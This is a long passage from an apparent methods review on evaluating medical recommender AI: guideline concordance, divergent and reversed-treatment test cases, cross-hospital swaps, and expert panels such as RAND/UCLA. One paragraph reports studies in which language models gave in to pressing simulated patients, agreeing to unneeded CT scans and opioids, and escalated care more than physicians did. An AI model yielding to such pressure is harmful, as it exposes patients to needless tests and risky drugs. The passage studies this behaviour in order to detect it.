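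Evaluators can handle this by recording each reason and checking whether the software had access to it, but the reasons are often missing. In Hendriks and colleagues' study, the board's decisions on breast reconstruction matched the guideline in only 4% of the 46 patients with complete data, and the notes gave no reason for the mismatch in 91%. The notes did not mention reconstruction for 74 of the 103 patients for whom the board had recommended a mastectomy. The low match rate may therefore reflect how the notes were kept more than what the board thought.

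Unrecorded reasons also affect what a model learns. Suppose doctors withhold guideline-recommended chemotherapy from frail patients, most of whom are old, but do not record frailty. A model that imitates them will learn to withhold it from old patients, including a fit 75-year-old whom the same doctors would have treated. A comparison with the guideline counts the model's unjustified departure as the same mismatch as the doctors' justified ones.

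### Whether following guidelines helps patients

If trials support a recommendation, their results give a rough estimate of how much patients would benefit from higher concordance. Suppose a drug reduces mortality from 10% to 8% and 1,000 patients are eligible for it. Raising concordance from 80% to 90% would give the drug to 100 more patients and prevent about two deaths, if they resemble the trial patients. The same increase would prevent no deaths if the drug had no effect.

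Researchers can use hospital records to check whether patients who received guideline-concordant care did better, but the results are hard to interpret. Tsan, Stock and colleagues (2012), in *Mortality and guideline-concordant care for older patients with schizophrenia*, followed 49,173 male American veterans aged 50 or over for up to eight years. They counted how many of 11 types of care each man received each year. The American Psychiatric Association recommended all 11, which included heart care, counselling and help with stopping smoking. The men fell into three groups.

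| Group | Average types of care per year | Died during the study | Death rate after adjustment, compared with the high-care group |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5.4 | 26% | – |
| Moderate | 3.8 | 36% | 41% higher |
| Low and falling | 1.9 | 31% | 6% lower |

The comparison between the high and moderate groups suggests that guideline-concordant care saves lives, but the men who received the least care had the lowest adjusted death rate. Tsan and colleagues suggest that these men needed less care because they had fewer other illnesses, although they were older on average. They adjusted for age and recorded illness, but records capture only part of a patient's health, so confounding by indication could still explain the pattern.

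The researchers also scored each man for every type of care he received, whether or not he needed it. A non-smoker of normal weight had little chance of scoring for smoking or weight management, so his good health could look like poor concordance. A better measure would take only the recommendations that applied to each man and count how many his doctors had followed.

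## Testing cases where usual practice and evidence differ

Only divergent cases, in which usual practice and the best evidence point to different treatments, can tell a model that copies doctors from one that follows the evidence. If divergent cases make up a share $d$ of a test, the overall score is

$$\text{score} = (1-d)\,s_o + d\,s_d$$

where $s_o$ is the score on ordinary cases and $s_d$ the score on divergent ones. Suppose $d$ is 5%. A model that gets 95% of ordinary cases right and every divergent case wrong scores 90.25%. A model that gets 90% of both kinds right scores 90%, so the average puts the model that follows habit slightly ahead.

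The remedy is to deliberately collect cases where usual practice and evidence differ, and to score them separately. This also takes far fewer cases than random sampling. If a model follows usual practice in 10% of these cases, a test with 29 of them has a 95% chance of catching it at least once. A random sample in which 5% of cases differ in this way would need about 600 cases for the same chance.

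Divergent cases also need controls, because a model that always opposed usual practice would get them all right. For oxygen in suspected heart attacks, the divergent case is a patient with normal blood oxygen, and the control is a similar patient whose blood oxygen is low and who does need it. It also helps to record whether each answer matches the evidence, usual practice or neither, since an answer that matches neither is a mistake but not a sign that the model is following usual practice.

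### Reversed treatments and low-value care

Evaluators can build test cases from treatments that doctors commonly gave until trials showed they were ineffective or harmful. The evaluator describes a patient who would once have received one of these treatments, asks the model for a plan and records whether the plan includes it.

Lists of such reversals already exist. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, included a published catalogue of 395 reversals in a larger collection of medical claims. He also had 22 language models grade the evidence behind claims, and their grades were no better than chance. A model's grade for the evidence behind its advice is therefore a poor substitute for testing the advice.

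A recent reversal in cancer care shows how to build a test. Sacituzumab govitecan is an antibody that carries a chemotherapy drug to tumour cells. According to *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026), the European Association of Urology's 2024 guideline advised doctors to consider it for urothelial cancer, the most common kind of bladder cancer. In a larger trial, TROPiCS-04, patients on sacituzumab govitecan did not live significantly longer than patients on standard chemotherapy. The manufacturer withdrew its US approval for this cancer, and the 2025 guideline dropped the recommendation.

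The test patient could be a 68-year-old man whose urothelial cancer has spread and kept growing through chemotherapy, immunotherapy and a newer antibody drug. The evaluator asks for the next treatment in three versions of the case:

| Version | Correct answer about the drug | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Urothelial cancer, late 2025 | Do not recommend it | The model relies on superseded guidance |
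| The same patient, April 2024 | It is an option | The model ignores the date |
| Advanced triple-negative breast cancer after two earlier treatments, late 2025 | Recommend it | The model does not know the drug or avoids it everywhere |

The breast cancer version is the control, because the drug is still an established treatment for that disease. Without this control, a model that had never learned about the drug would pass the test.

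A model can also pass by luck. Several treatments are possible for this man, so a model that still treats the drug as suitable may happen to name another one. Running the case many times, with small changes to the patient, reduces this risk. Asking directly whether the drug is suitable would be quicker, but it would also hint that something is wrong. *Dense Clinical Contrasts* also warns that a model may defend outdated advice with studies that were good evidence at the time, so a well-argued answer may still be outdated.

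Famous reversals in medical advice make easy tests because thousands of articles discuss them. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a broader test from 721 changes between editions of clinical guidelines. Each question offers the current advice, the superseded advice, two other plausible but wrong answers, and "I don't know". GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, chose the current advice 70.7% of the time and the superseded advice 15.1%. It chose the other two wrong answers a combined 2.9% of the time, about a tenth as often per answer as the superseded advice, so most of its mistakes were outdated advice rather than random errors.

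The models' accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the date their training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest that this is because newer advice appears less often in the training text. An evaluator should therefore include guideline changes from the year or two before a model's training data ended, since a model can miss changes it had the chance to learn.

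A model given new guidance may still not apply all of it. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models revised guidelines and checked whether they recognised each change and applied it fully. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, recognised the revision in 90.8% of its answers but fully incorporated it in only 58.5%. Even the strongest model had a gap of 20.1 percentage points between the two rates. In a sample of 300 answers that two clinicians reviewed, 144 incorporated the revision incompletely, and 61 of those were clinically wrong. Evaluators should therefore score the treatment plan and give no credit for mentioning that the guidance has changed.

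Low-value care is another source of test cases. *Relative importance and interactions of factors influencing low-value care provision*, a Swedish survey experiment, defines it as care that is unlikely to benefit patients, given its harms and costs, the alternatives and what patients want. Examples include scans for ordinary low back pain and antibiotics for many respiratory infections. An estimated 10% to 30% of health services are low-value, so records of usual practice contain many examples. Choosing Wisely, a campaign that began in the United States and has spread to more than 20 countries, publishes lists of practices to avoid, which evaluators can turn into test cases.

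Lists of low-value care are partly local too. *Identifying Low Value Care Practices in UK Paediatric Intensive Care Units* compared British specialists' priorities with five from North American adult intensive care and found only one clear overlap, which was continuing antibiotics without need. Some of that difference must come from treating children instead of adults. Still, an evaluator who used only one country's list would miss habits that doctors there have not questioned.

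A model may also recommend low-value care for reasons other than habit. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) simulated emergency patients who pressed for care they did not need. On average, models agreed to 44.0% of requests for CT scans and 27.2% of requests for opioids. The paper suggests that training data covers the dangers of opioids much more than the slower harms of scans. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that most of the language models it tested escalated care unnecessarily more often than physicians did. To distinguish habit from yielding to pressure or general caution, an evaluator can run each case with and without an insistent patient, and include equally unnecessary tests that doctors rarely order. A model that has learned a habit will suggest the commonly ordered test far more often than the rarely ordered one.

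### The same patient in another hospital

Another kind of test keeps the patient fixed and changes the hospital, the country or the date. The evaluator decides beforehand whether the answer should change, as it should when two countries' guidelines differ but not when only the hospital's name does. Language models can give different answers to identical questions, so the evaluator should also run each version several times and check whether the answers vary more between hospitals than between repeats of the same version.

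In *What would other emergency stroke teams do?*, Pearn, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 88,928 patients who had reached one of 132 hospitals in England and Wales within four hours of a stroke. The model used ten items, including the hospital, to predict whether a patient would receive thrombolysis, a treatment that dissolves the clot causing a stroke. It was right 85% of the time. The researchers then had the model predict treatment for 10,000 patients kept out of the training data, changing only the hospital. The predicted share receiving thrombolysis ranged from 10% at one hospital to 45% at another.

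They also found that patients' characteristics alone explained 36% of the real variation between hospitals, the hospital and its speed in scanning patients explained 74%, and the two together explained 95%. The first two figures add up to more than 95% because they overlap, as they would if some hospitals that favour the treatment also see more suitable patients. The variation therefore can't be divided exactly between patients and hospitals, but the hospital clearly accounts for more of it.

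The swap shows that hospitals differ, but outside evidence is needed to tell which of them is closer to the best treatment. Trials had found that early thrombolysis reduces disability. Pearn, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *A machine learning study of the effect of thrombolysis on outcome*, estimated the benefit in the same national registry. Thrombolysis improved the odds of leaving hospital with little or no disability by up to 2.5 times, and the benefit disappeared about five and a half hours after the stroke began, compared with 2 times and about six hours in the trials. The registry estimate depends on adjusting for the right patient characteristics, but its agreement with the trials makes it hard to argue that thrombolysis fails in ordinary hospitals.

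In these data, the clearest cases where practice differs from evidence are among patients who were ideal for thrombolysis: under 80, with a fairly severe stroke caused by a clot, a known start time, a rapid scan and no earlier disability. Half of the hospitals gave thrombolysis to at least 90% of these patients, but some gave it to far fewer. A recommender trained at one of those hospitals could learn to withhold it. The right rate for less suitable patients is uncertain, so it would be a mistake to treat the hospital with a 45% rate as correct for all patients and the one with a 10% rate as wrong.

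### Google's test of regional and revised guidance

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) automated the swapping of country and date. The team, almost all at Google Research, used 436 articles from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors, with 354 from US editions and 82 from international editions of the same topics. They used one of Google's Gemini models to turn the articles into diagnostic criteria and treatment trees, and then into patient descriptions with reference answers. Automatic checks compared the results with the source text.

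This produced 3,200 general scenarios, divided equally between diagnosis, investigations, treatment and complications. Two further sets isolate differences in guidance:

- **Region:** 731 pairs, in which the US and international editions give different advice. One describes a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% risk of heart disease or stroke over ten years. The US edition recommends a statin for nearly everyone of her age with diabetes. The international edition, which here follows NICE, offers one routinely only from a risk of 10%.
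- **Date:** 630 scenarios from 140 US articles with substantive changes between December 2025 and September 2026. One describes a 57-year-old man with mildly raised blood pressure and a ten-year risk of 8.4%. The older guidance started drugs at 10%, and the newer guidance starts them at 7.5%.

The researchers tested seven Gemini models, all from the smaller Flash and Flash Lite lines. They measured adherence as the share of plans that received the top mark on a four-point scale.

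| Test | No added information | With web search | With the matching or revised guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US versions | about 69% | 0.4 points lower | 82.4% |
| International versions | about 58% | 4.2 points higher | 77.0% |
| Revised guidance | 70.9% | 4.6 points higher | 15.0 points higher |

The models scored 11.1 points higher on the US versions than on the international ones (about 69% against 58%, calculated from the published gains). Giving them the matching edition of the guideline cut the gap to 5.4 points. Giving them the wrong region's edition sharply lowered scores on both versions, and with the superseded edition, every model scored below its own baseline on revised guidance. The models follow the guideline they are given, so a hospital that supplies an outdated one could get worse advice than if it supplied none.

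Some answers to the international cases mixed local vocabulary with American medicine. For example, a plan might mention NHS services and the 999 emergency number but apply a US threshold for treatment. A doctor skimming it could easily assume that the model had adapted to Britain.

The 11.1-point gap is good evidence of an American default, but it does not measure how often the models failed to adapt. With scores of 69% and 58%, they could have got both versions right in anywhere from 27% to 58% of pairs. Counting those pairs would be more informative than comparing two averages. Similarly, the 29% of plans that failed on revised guidance include some that followed neither edition. Bergamaschi and colleagues say that models frequently fell back on superseded advice, but their adherence score does not separate this from other mistakes.

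The regional pairs also test whether a model uses the right guideline for the place, which is slightly different from testing whether it follows habit or evidence. In the statin example, the American and British guidelines both draw on trials but differ over how large a benefit justifies treating everyone. A model that gives the American answer for a British patient has used the wrong guideline, but the treatment it recommends may not work any less well. Cases based on revised guidance test habit against evidence more directly when the revision follows new evidence.

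Gemini 3.8 Flash graded all the plans. For each one, it listed the main actions in the plan and in the reference answer, noted the differences, and gave one of four marks, from "adherent" down to "major deviation", which covers dangerous treatments and missed emergencies. On 200 AI-written plans, its mark matched the physicians' in 178 (89.0%) and was within one step of theirs in 192 (96.0%).

These figures probably overstate how well the grader would match independent physicians. The physicians saw an earlier version's mark before confirming or correcting it, and the researchers adjusted the grader's instructions using the same 200 cases. The physicians also rated 158 of the plans adherent, so a grader that rated every plan adherent would have agreed with them 79% of the time. Chance-corrected agreement (kappa) is about 0.67. Of the 42 plans that physicians marked down, the grader rated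 13 adherent. Only one plan was a major deviation, so the results can't show whether the grader recognises dangerous advice. The researchers also did not validate the grader separately on the regional and revised scenarios.

Google also used its own models at every stage of testing its models. If Gemini misread a threshold while writing a reference answer, another Gemini model could make the same mistake and receive full marks. Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and call for independent blinded validation. The BMJ licence prevents them from releasing the scenarios, so outsiders would have to rebuild the test from the published method. Shared bias is less likely to explain differences between the US and international versions, since the same grader marked both sets of answers.

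On the general scenarios, the models scored between 71.6% and 83.1% unaided, and web search added only 0.8 points on average. A condensed extract of the right article raised the best model's score to 96.2%, compared with 92.4% for the full article. The full article's advice for other kinds of patient seems to have lowered the score. The unaided and web search results alone could therefore give the false impression that the models rarely needed outside information.

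The study also asked nine primary care physicians to write plans for 200 scenarios, then revise them after seeing a model's advice. Adherence rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. More than half the scenarios came from emergency, hospital or specialist care, and no comparison group revised its plans without AI. The grading penalises omissions more than extra tests, which favours a model that lists everything. The result shows that the advice made plans more complete, but not that patients would do better.

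BMJ's two editions mainly reflect wealthy health systems. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* collected 4,792 guidelines from several countries and international bodies, and these could be used to create swaps between more places.

### Training in one hospital and testing in another

A recommender trained at one hospital will usually agree less often with doctors at another. The drop may come from different patients, different habits or both. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives a formula for dividing it:

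$$E_1[\ell] - E_0[\ell] = \left(E_1[Z_0] - E_0[Z_0]\right) + E_1[Z_1 - Z_0]$$

Here $\ell$ is 1 when the recommendation differs from the doctor's choice and 0 when it matches. $Z_0$ is the mismatch rate for a given kind of patient at the training hospital, and $Z_1$ is the rate for the same kind of patient at the new one. $E_0$ and $E_1$ are averages over each hospital's patients. The first bracket measures the effect of seeing different patients, and the last term measures the effect of doctors treating similar patients differently.

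| | Training hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with mild disease | 80% | 50% |
| Mismatches, mild disease | 10% | 20% |
| Mismatches, severe disease | 30% | 40% |
| Mismatches, all patients | 14% | 30% |

In this example, the mismatch rate rises by 16 percentage points. If the new hospital's doctors had treated each kind of patient as the training hospital's doctors did, the rate would have been 20% (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30%). Six of the 16 points therefore come from the different mix of patients, and ten come from differences in treatment.

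The calculation works only for kinds of patients both hospitals see. If the training hospital never treated children, its data cannot show how it would have treated the children at the new hospital. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) therefore makes the comparison on a shared group of patients, and separately measures the effect of moving from each hospital's own patients to that group.

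Habit doesn't account for all of the ten points either, since records leave out things such as frailty, and some hospitals record much more than others. *FoMoH* (2025) moved a model from Stanford to Columbia University's medical centre, where it did worse than the same kind of model trained locally. Columbia's records contained an average of 118.4 distinct events a year, compared with 28.6 at Stanford. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) warns that a model may work for new patients but not when a new hospital measures patients differently. Both papers concern predictions about patients, but a treatment recommender uses the same kinds of records.

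An evaluator can avoid part of this problem by training one model at each hospital and giving both the same patients. *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* (2026) did this for models that track how ill a patient is from hour to hour. For a typical patient, the scores from the two hospitals' models had a correlation of 0.54 or 0.59, depending on which hospital the patient came from. Models trained at the same hospital reached about 0.9, which shows how much disagreement to expect from chance alone. For about one patient in seven or eight, the scores from one hospital's model tended to rise while those from the other's fell.

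When the two hospitals' models disagree on a case, usual practice and evidence may differ there. A reviewer can look up the trial evidence for each of these cases and check which model's recommendation it supports. The method misses any habit that both hospitals share, so it works best with hospitals in different countries. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) argues that claims about a treatment policy should state which site and patients they are based on, since a policy validated in one hospital may fail in another with different staffing or documentation.

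### Planting a habit in simulated data

If a test on real data finds no habit, the evaluator cannot tell whether there was none or the test missed it. Simulated data can resolve this, because the evaluator decides what habit they contain. *The Medkit-Learn(ing) Environment* (2021) describes a simulator for studying medical decisions, though a short program is enough for a simple simulation.

Suppose 7,000 simulated patients have the same infection, with 5,000 admitted on weekdays and 2,000 at weekends. Drug A cures 80% of the patients who receive it and drug B cures 70%, regardless of the day. The simulated doctors give A on weekdays and B at weekends for no medical reason. The evaluator trains a recommender on the doctors' decisions and then applies each test to it.

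| Test | Model that copies the doctors | Model that always recommends A |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the doctors | 100% | 71% |
| Agreement with the better treatment | 71% | 100% |
| Advice changes when only the day changes | All patients | No patients |
| Patients cured if everyone follows the advice | 5,400 | 5,600 |

The worse model again matches the doctors' choices more often, but changing the day reveals the habit. Real habits are rarely this consistent, so the evaluator should repeat the test with simulated doctors who give B to only 60%, 30% or 10% of weekend patients, to find the weakest habit it can detect. Some simulated hospitals should have no such habit, to measure how often the test gives a false positive.

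The test can also miss a planted habit. Records that leave out the day may still name the doctor on duty, and a model can learn from them that weekend doctors' patients get B. Changing only the day would then have no effect, even though the model still has the habit. It is better for one person to plant the habit and another to look for it, since someone who knows about weekends will check weekends first. Even then, a test that finds every planted habit may miss a real one, because a real habit is likely to be mixed up with differences between patients that no simulator includes.

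### When following local practice is right

Some local differences in treatment are justified. If bacteria in one city often resist an antibiotic, doctors there should choose another, even if the first works well elsewhere. A recommender should not suggest a drug that the hospital cannot obtain or that regulators do not allow, such as metamizole in the United States. A test that counted every departure from an international guideline as habit would penalise a model for getting these cases right.

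To separate the two, an evaluator can vary the reason and the place independently. Suppose a guideline advises against an antibiotic once 20% of local bacteria resist it. The evaluator writes four versions of one case, with the patient in city X or city Y and resistance at 5% or 30%, and asks for each many times. Suppose the model recommends the antibiotic this often:

| | Resistance 5% | Resistance 30% |
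|---|---|---|
| City X | 90% | 80% |
| City Y | 20% | 10% |

Raising resistance lowers the recommendation rate by 10 points, while moving the patient to the other city lowers it by 70, so the model is responding mainly to the name of the city. A model that adapted to resistance would recommend the antibiotic when resistance is low (left-hand column) and avoid it when resistance is high (right-hand column), in both cities.

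This works only when the case states the reason. If it leaves out the resistance rate, guessing from the city is sensible, and a doctor might do the same. The evaluator should list the acceptable reasons before seeing any answers, because it is easy to find a local justification for almost any choice afterwards. Pearn and colleagues ruled out one such justification, that slow scanning accounts for a hospital's low use of thrombolysis. They kept each patient's scanning time fixed when they changed the hospital, so slow scans cannot explain the range from 10% to 45%.

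An evaluator can test the effects of law and drug supply in the same way, by stating whether a drug is available. Differences in what countries consider worth paying for are harder to test, because trials alone cannot settle them. One solution is to state which guideline takes priority. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, a German study, told its language models to use the German guideline first, then the European one, with American guidance only as a supplement. An evaluator can then mark answers against the stated order, and change the order to see whether the advice changes.

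Advice that fits local guidelines still needs a separate check for safety. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan primary care clinics that used a language model in 2024. The model's treatment guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but the reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the clinicians' final notes.

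## Review by expert panels

In the Kenyan clinics, reviewers found harmful advice that comparison with local guidelines had missed, because they read each record and considered how the advice would affect the patient. An expert panel does this systematically. Several doctors rate each recommendation, and their combined rating becomes the reference standard. A panel can approve a recommendation that differs from the treatment the patient received, which a concordance study would count as a mismatch. It can also reject a recommendation that matches the treatment given, and it can judge recommendations for patients whom no guideline covers.

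### How a panel works

The usual model is the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles developed it in the 1980s to study how often doctors used procedures on patients who were unlikely to benefit. It works like this:

1. The organisers summarise the evidence on a treatment and list the situations in which a doctor might use it, in enough detail that patients in the same situation are much alike.
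2. About nine experts, each working alone, rate the treatment in every situation from 1 to 9. A 9 means that the expected benefits far outweigh the expected harms, a 1 means the opposite, and a 5 means that the two are about equal or that the expert cannot tell. Cost does not count.
3. The experts meet, see how their own ratings compare with everyone else's, and discuss the differences.
4. They rate everything again. Nobody has to agree.
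5. The organisers take the median rating. From 7 to 9 the treatment is appropriate, from 4 to 6 uncertain, and from 1 to 3 inappropriate.

If the panel splits, the treatment is classified as uncertain regardless of the median rating. For a panel of nine, a common rule defines a split as at least three ratings from 1 to 3 and at least three from 7 to 9. For example, ratings of 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9 have a median of 8, but three experts think the treatment does more harm than good, so it counts as uncertain rather than appropriate.

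The first round takes place before any discussion so that junior doctors cannot defer to their seniors.

The organisers of a panel should hide whether a person or a machine wrote each treatment plan. They should rewrite all the plans in the same format, since a doctor's abbreviations would reveal the source. To check that this worked, they can ask panellists to guess who or what wrote each plan. If there are equal numbers of human and machine plans and the guesses are right much more than half the time, the sources were not well hidden. The organisers should also hide what happened to the patient, because people judge a decision more harshly when they know it ended badly. They should decide in advance when a disagreement requires another rater, and avoid panellists who work for the developer or whose own decisions are in the software's training data.

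### A blinded panel in Bangkok

Suwanvecho and colleagues used a blinded panel to evaluate Watson for Oncology at Bumrungrad International Hospital. They took patients treated there for breast, colon, lung or rectal cancer in 2017 and 2018, and paired each patient's treatment with one of Watson's green options. The treating doctors had not seen Watson's advice. Where the two treatments differed, a panel of the hospital's oncologists judged them without knowing which was Watson's.

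| Panel's verdict | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Identical treatments, not reviewed | 166 |
| Different but equally acceptable | 21 |
| Both acceptable, Watson's preferred | 18 |
| Both acceptable, the hospital's preferred | 14 |
| Only Watson's acceptable | 19 |
| Only the hospital's acceptable | 47 |
| Neither acceptable | 28 |
| Total | 313 |

A concordance study would have reported only the 53% agreement. The panel found Watson's option acceptable in 72 of the 147 pairs that differed, so by the panel's standard nearly half of these mismatches were not errors by Watson. It found the hospital's treatment acceptable in 100 of the 147. When the panel favoured one side, it chose the hospital's treatment 61 times and Watson's 37 times.

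The paper's headline figure is that 70% of Watson's options were identical to the hospital's treatment or acceptable alternatives. This excludes the 19 pairs in which only Watson's option was acceptable. If those are included and all the identical treatments are assumed to be acceptable, 76% of Watson's options were acceptable, compared with 85% of the hospital's treatments. The panel did not assess the identical treatments, but some were probably unacceptable, since it rejected both treatments in 19% of the pairs that differed.

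The bigger problem is that the panel defined an "acceptable" treatment as one that complied with the hospital's own practices. Blinding stopped the oncologists from favouring a plan because a colleague had written it, but they could still favour it because it was what the hospital usually did. They may also have recognised the hospital's usual drug combinations. The result is therefore closer to concordance with a local standard than the blinding suggests.

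The panel's notes give varied reasons for its judgments. In one case of advanced lung cancer, it preferred Watson's osimertinib to the hospital's gefitinib because it considered osimertinib more effective. In another case it preferred Watson's drug because it was more affordable, a reason the RAND/UCLA method excludes. It rejected one of Watson's chemotherapy combinations as too toxic for a 75-year-old. For one patient with rectal cancer it rejected both treatments as out of date, although its 2019 judgment came a year or two after the treatment decision. IBM funded the study and employed several of its authors.

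### AI and physicians in virtual urgent care

K Health, an American company, makes software that questions patients by chat and then gives their doctor suggested diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals. The company trained it on records from a large American telehealth clinic and added rules based on guidelines. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) compared the software's advice with physicians' final decisions in 461 video visits to an urgent care clinic run with Cedars-Sinai, a Californian hospital group. Most of the patients had coughs, sore throats or urinary symptoms.

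The software and the physician agreed on everything in 262 of the 461 visits (56.8%). Physician adjudicators then reviewed the other 199 visits and a random 85 of the 262, and the researchers weighted the results to represent all 461.

| Rating | AI recommendations | Physicians' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

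The adjudicators rated the AI higher in 20.8% of visits and the physician higher in 11.3%. They marked some physicians down for prescribing antibiotics for viral infections, a common habit that evidence does not support. This panel gave the AI credit for avoiding it. In about 5% of visits, the adjudicators rated both the AI and the physician inadequate or worse.

About two-thirds of the AI's net lead came from urinary cases, which made up a fifth of the sample. In these cases, the adjudicators preferred the AI in 40.8% of visits and the physician in 9.2%. For respiratory symptoms, the most common reason for a visit, they preferred the AI in 15.9% and the physician in 11.7%. There was no difference for vaginal symptoms.

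The adjudicators knew which plan came from the AI, because its structured format differed from the physicians' notes. K Health paid for the study, and its employees took part in the adjudication. The results exclude 133 visits in which the AI gave no advice because its confidence was too low, so they provide little evidence about harder cases. Other features of the design put the AI at a disadvantage. It had only the patient's chat answers and medical record, while the adjudicators also read a transcript of the consultation. The physicians could have scrolled down to read the AI's suggestions before deciding, though nobody knows how many did. Zeltzer and colleagues had no information on whether patients got better.

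Panels can also rate the decisions doctors make while using the software. In a simulated trial of Stanford's order recommender, 43 physicians entered orders for five invented cases, with the recommender available for only some of them. A panel scored how appropriate the orders were, and the scores were similar with and without the recommender. This is mild reassurance that the suggestions did not make physicians' orders worse. But five cases cover few of the situations in which a hospital's habits could matter, and if the panellists shared a habit the recommender had learned, they would have scored orders that reflected it as appropriate.

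### How much experts disagree

Expert ratings are opinions, and experts often disagree. In the K Health study, a third adjudicator joined whenever the first two differed by more than one step on the four-step scale. This happened in 114 of the 199 visits in which the AI and the physician disagreed, but in only two of the 85 in which they agreed. The experts were therefore least consistent in the cases where their judgment was most needed. The reported kappa of 0.756 seems to indicate better agreement, but it describes the final scores, which adjudicators recorded after discussing the difficult cases.

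Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, measured how such disagreement affects software. Eleven consultants from one Glasgow intensive care unit graded the same 60 patient records on a five-point scale, from A for relatively stable to E for severely unstable. Each record contained six items, including heart rate, blood pressure and the doses of two drugs. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's grades, then ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from an outside intensive care database.

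The models often gave the same patient different grades. Kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01, no better than chance, to 0.48. Half of the outside records came from the hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the hour before a patient died. Agreement was lower for the patients who left alive (0.174 on Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters) than for those who died (0.267). A hospital that used one of these models to help decide who could leave intensive care would get different advice depending on which consultant had supplied the labels.

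Sixty records are very few for training a model, so small differences between consultants could have led to large differences between models. The labels also described how ill patients were, not which treatment they should have. But all the consultants worked in the same unit, so regional habits cannot explain why they disagreed.

Sylolypavan and colleagues found that training on the majority grade for each record consistently produced worse models than the best available alternative. They usually got better models by first excluding consultants whose grades a model could not learn to reproduce, then taking the majority grade among the rest. This favours consultants who apply a consistent rule, which is sensible when inconsistency is the problem, but a consultant who consistently applied a mistaken rule would also pass the filter.

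How much experts agree depends heavily on the question. Sylolypavan and colleagues cite studies with a kappa of 0.34 for pathologists classifying breast lesions, 0.28 for psychiatrists diagnosing major depression and 0.085 for annotators deciding whether chest X-ray reports indicated pneumonia. By contrast, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a kappa of about 0.90 among three adjudicators who checked diagnoses given by physicians and software. Checking an answer against a known diagnosis is easier than deciding how to treat someone, so high agreement on the first task does not imply high agreement on the second. An evaluator should report how the panel's ratings were spread before discussion, since an average of 5 could mean that everyone was unsure or that half the panel wanted the treatment and half thought it dangerous.

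### Finding a habit the whole panel shares

Ratings show when panellists disagree, but if they all share a mistaken habit, their agreement looks like reliable judgement. To evaluate their recommender, Ip and colleagues surveyed all the children's hormone specialists at Stanford Children's Health about the tests it suggested for three common reasons for referral. Such specialists can spot a pointless test that a model has picked up by accident, but they are less likely to notice one that they all order themselves.

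The choice of panel can strongly affect the verdict. Suppose 70% of doctors in region X and 20% in region Y consider a treatment appropriate, and a panel of nine decides by majority. A panel drawn at random from region X would approve the treatment about 90% of the time, and one from region Y about 2% of the time. A developer who consulted only one panel would get a seemingly decisive answer and have no reason to doubt it.

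The evaluator can therefore recruit from several regions and report each region's ratings separately. To learn whether a difference comes from habit, the evaluator can also randomly choose half the panellists in each region to read a neutral summary of the trial evidence before rating. Suppose a large trial has found that treatment B works less well than treatment A, and that doctors in region X usually prescribe B. The share of panellists who rate B appropriate might be:

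| | No summary | Summary of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Region X | 80% | 45% |
| Region Y | 30% | 25% |

If the four groups are the same size, the pooled approval rate is 45%, which describes neither region. Without the summary, the regions differ by 50 percentage points on the same patients. Reading about the trial lowers approval by 35 points in region X but only 5 in region Y, which suggests that much of the support for B came from unfamiliarity with the evidence. The remaining 20-point gap is harder to interpret. Panellists in region X may be reluctant to give up a familiar drug, or they may have good reason to think the trial's patients differ from theirs.

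With ten doctors in each group, chance probably doesn't explain the 50-point gap, but it could easily produce the 20-point one. Panellists who receive a summary may also guess that the evaluator wants them to change their minds. To check for this, the evaluator can include treatments for which the trials support usual practice. If ratings fall for those too, the panellists are reacting to being given a summary rather than to its contents. The summary also has to come from someone with no stake in the result, because the choice of trials can affect the ratings as much as the choice of panellists.

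When doctors in every region share a habit that no trial has tested, this design still misses it, because the panel can only report that experts agree.

### Physician-written rubrics

A panel is too slow to rate every answer from every new model, so some developers build benchmarks in which physicians write or rate the rubrics once and an automated grader then applies them. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built such a benchmark from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice. NOHARM has 100 core cases in ten specialties and 1,000 variants, changed in ways that should not affect the advice.

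Eight language models proposed actions for each case, such as "order a blood count", and the researchers merged duplicates, leaving 4,249 actions. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action on a version of the RAND/UCLA scale that also records how badly a mistake could harm the patient. Leaving out an action rated 9 or recommending one rated 1 counts as a potentially severe error. An action received a severe label only if all three raters agreed.

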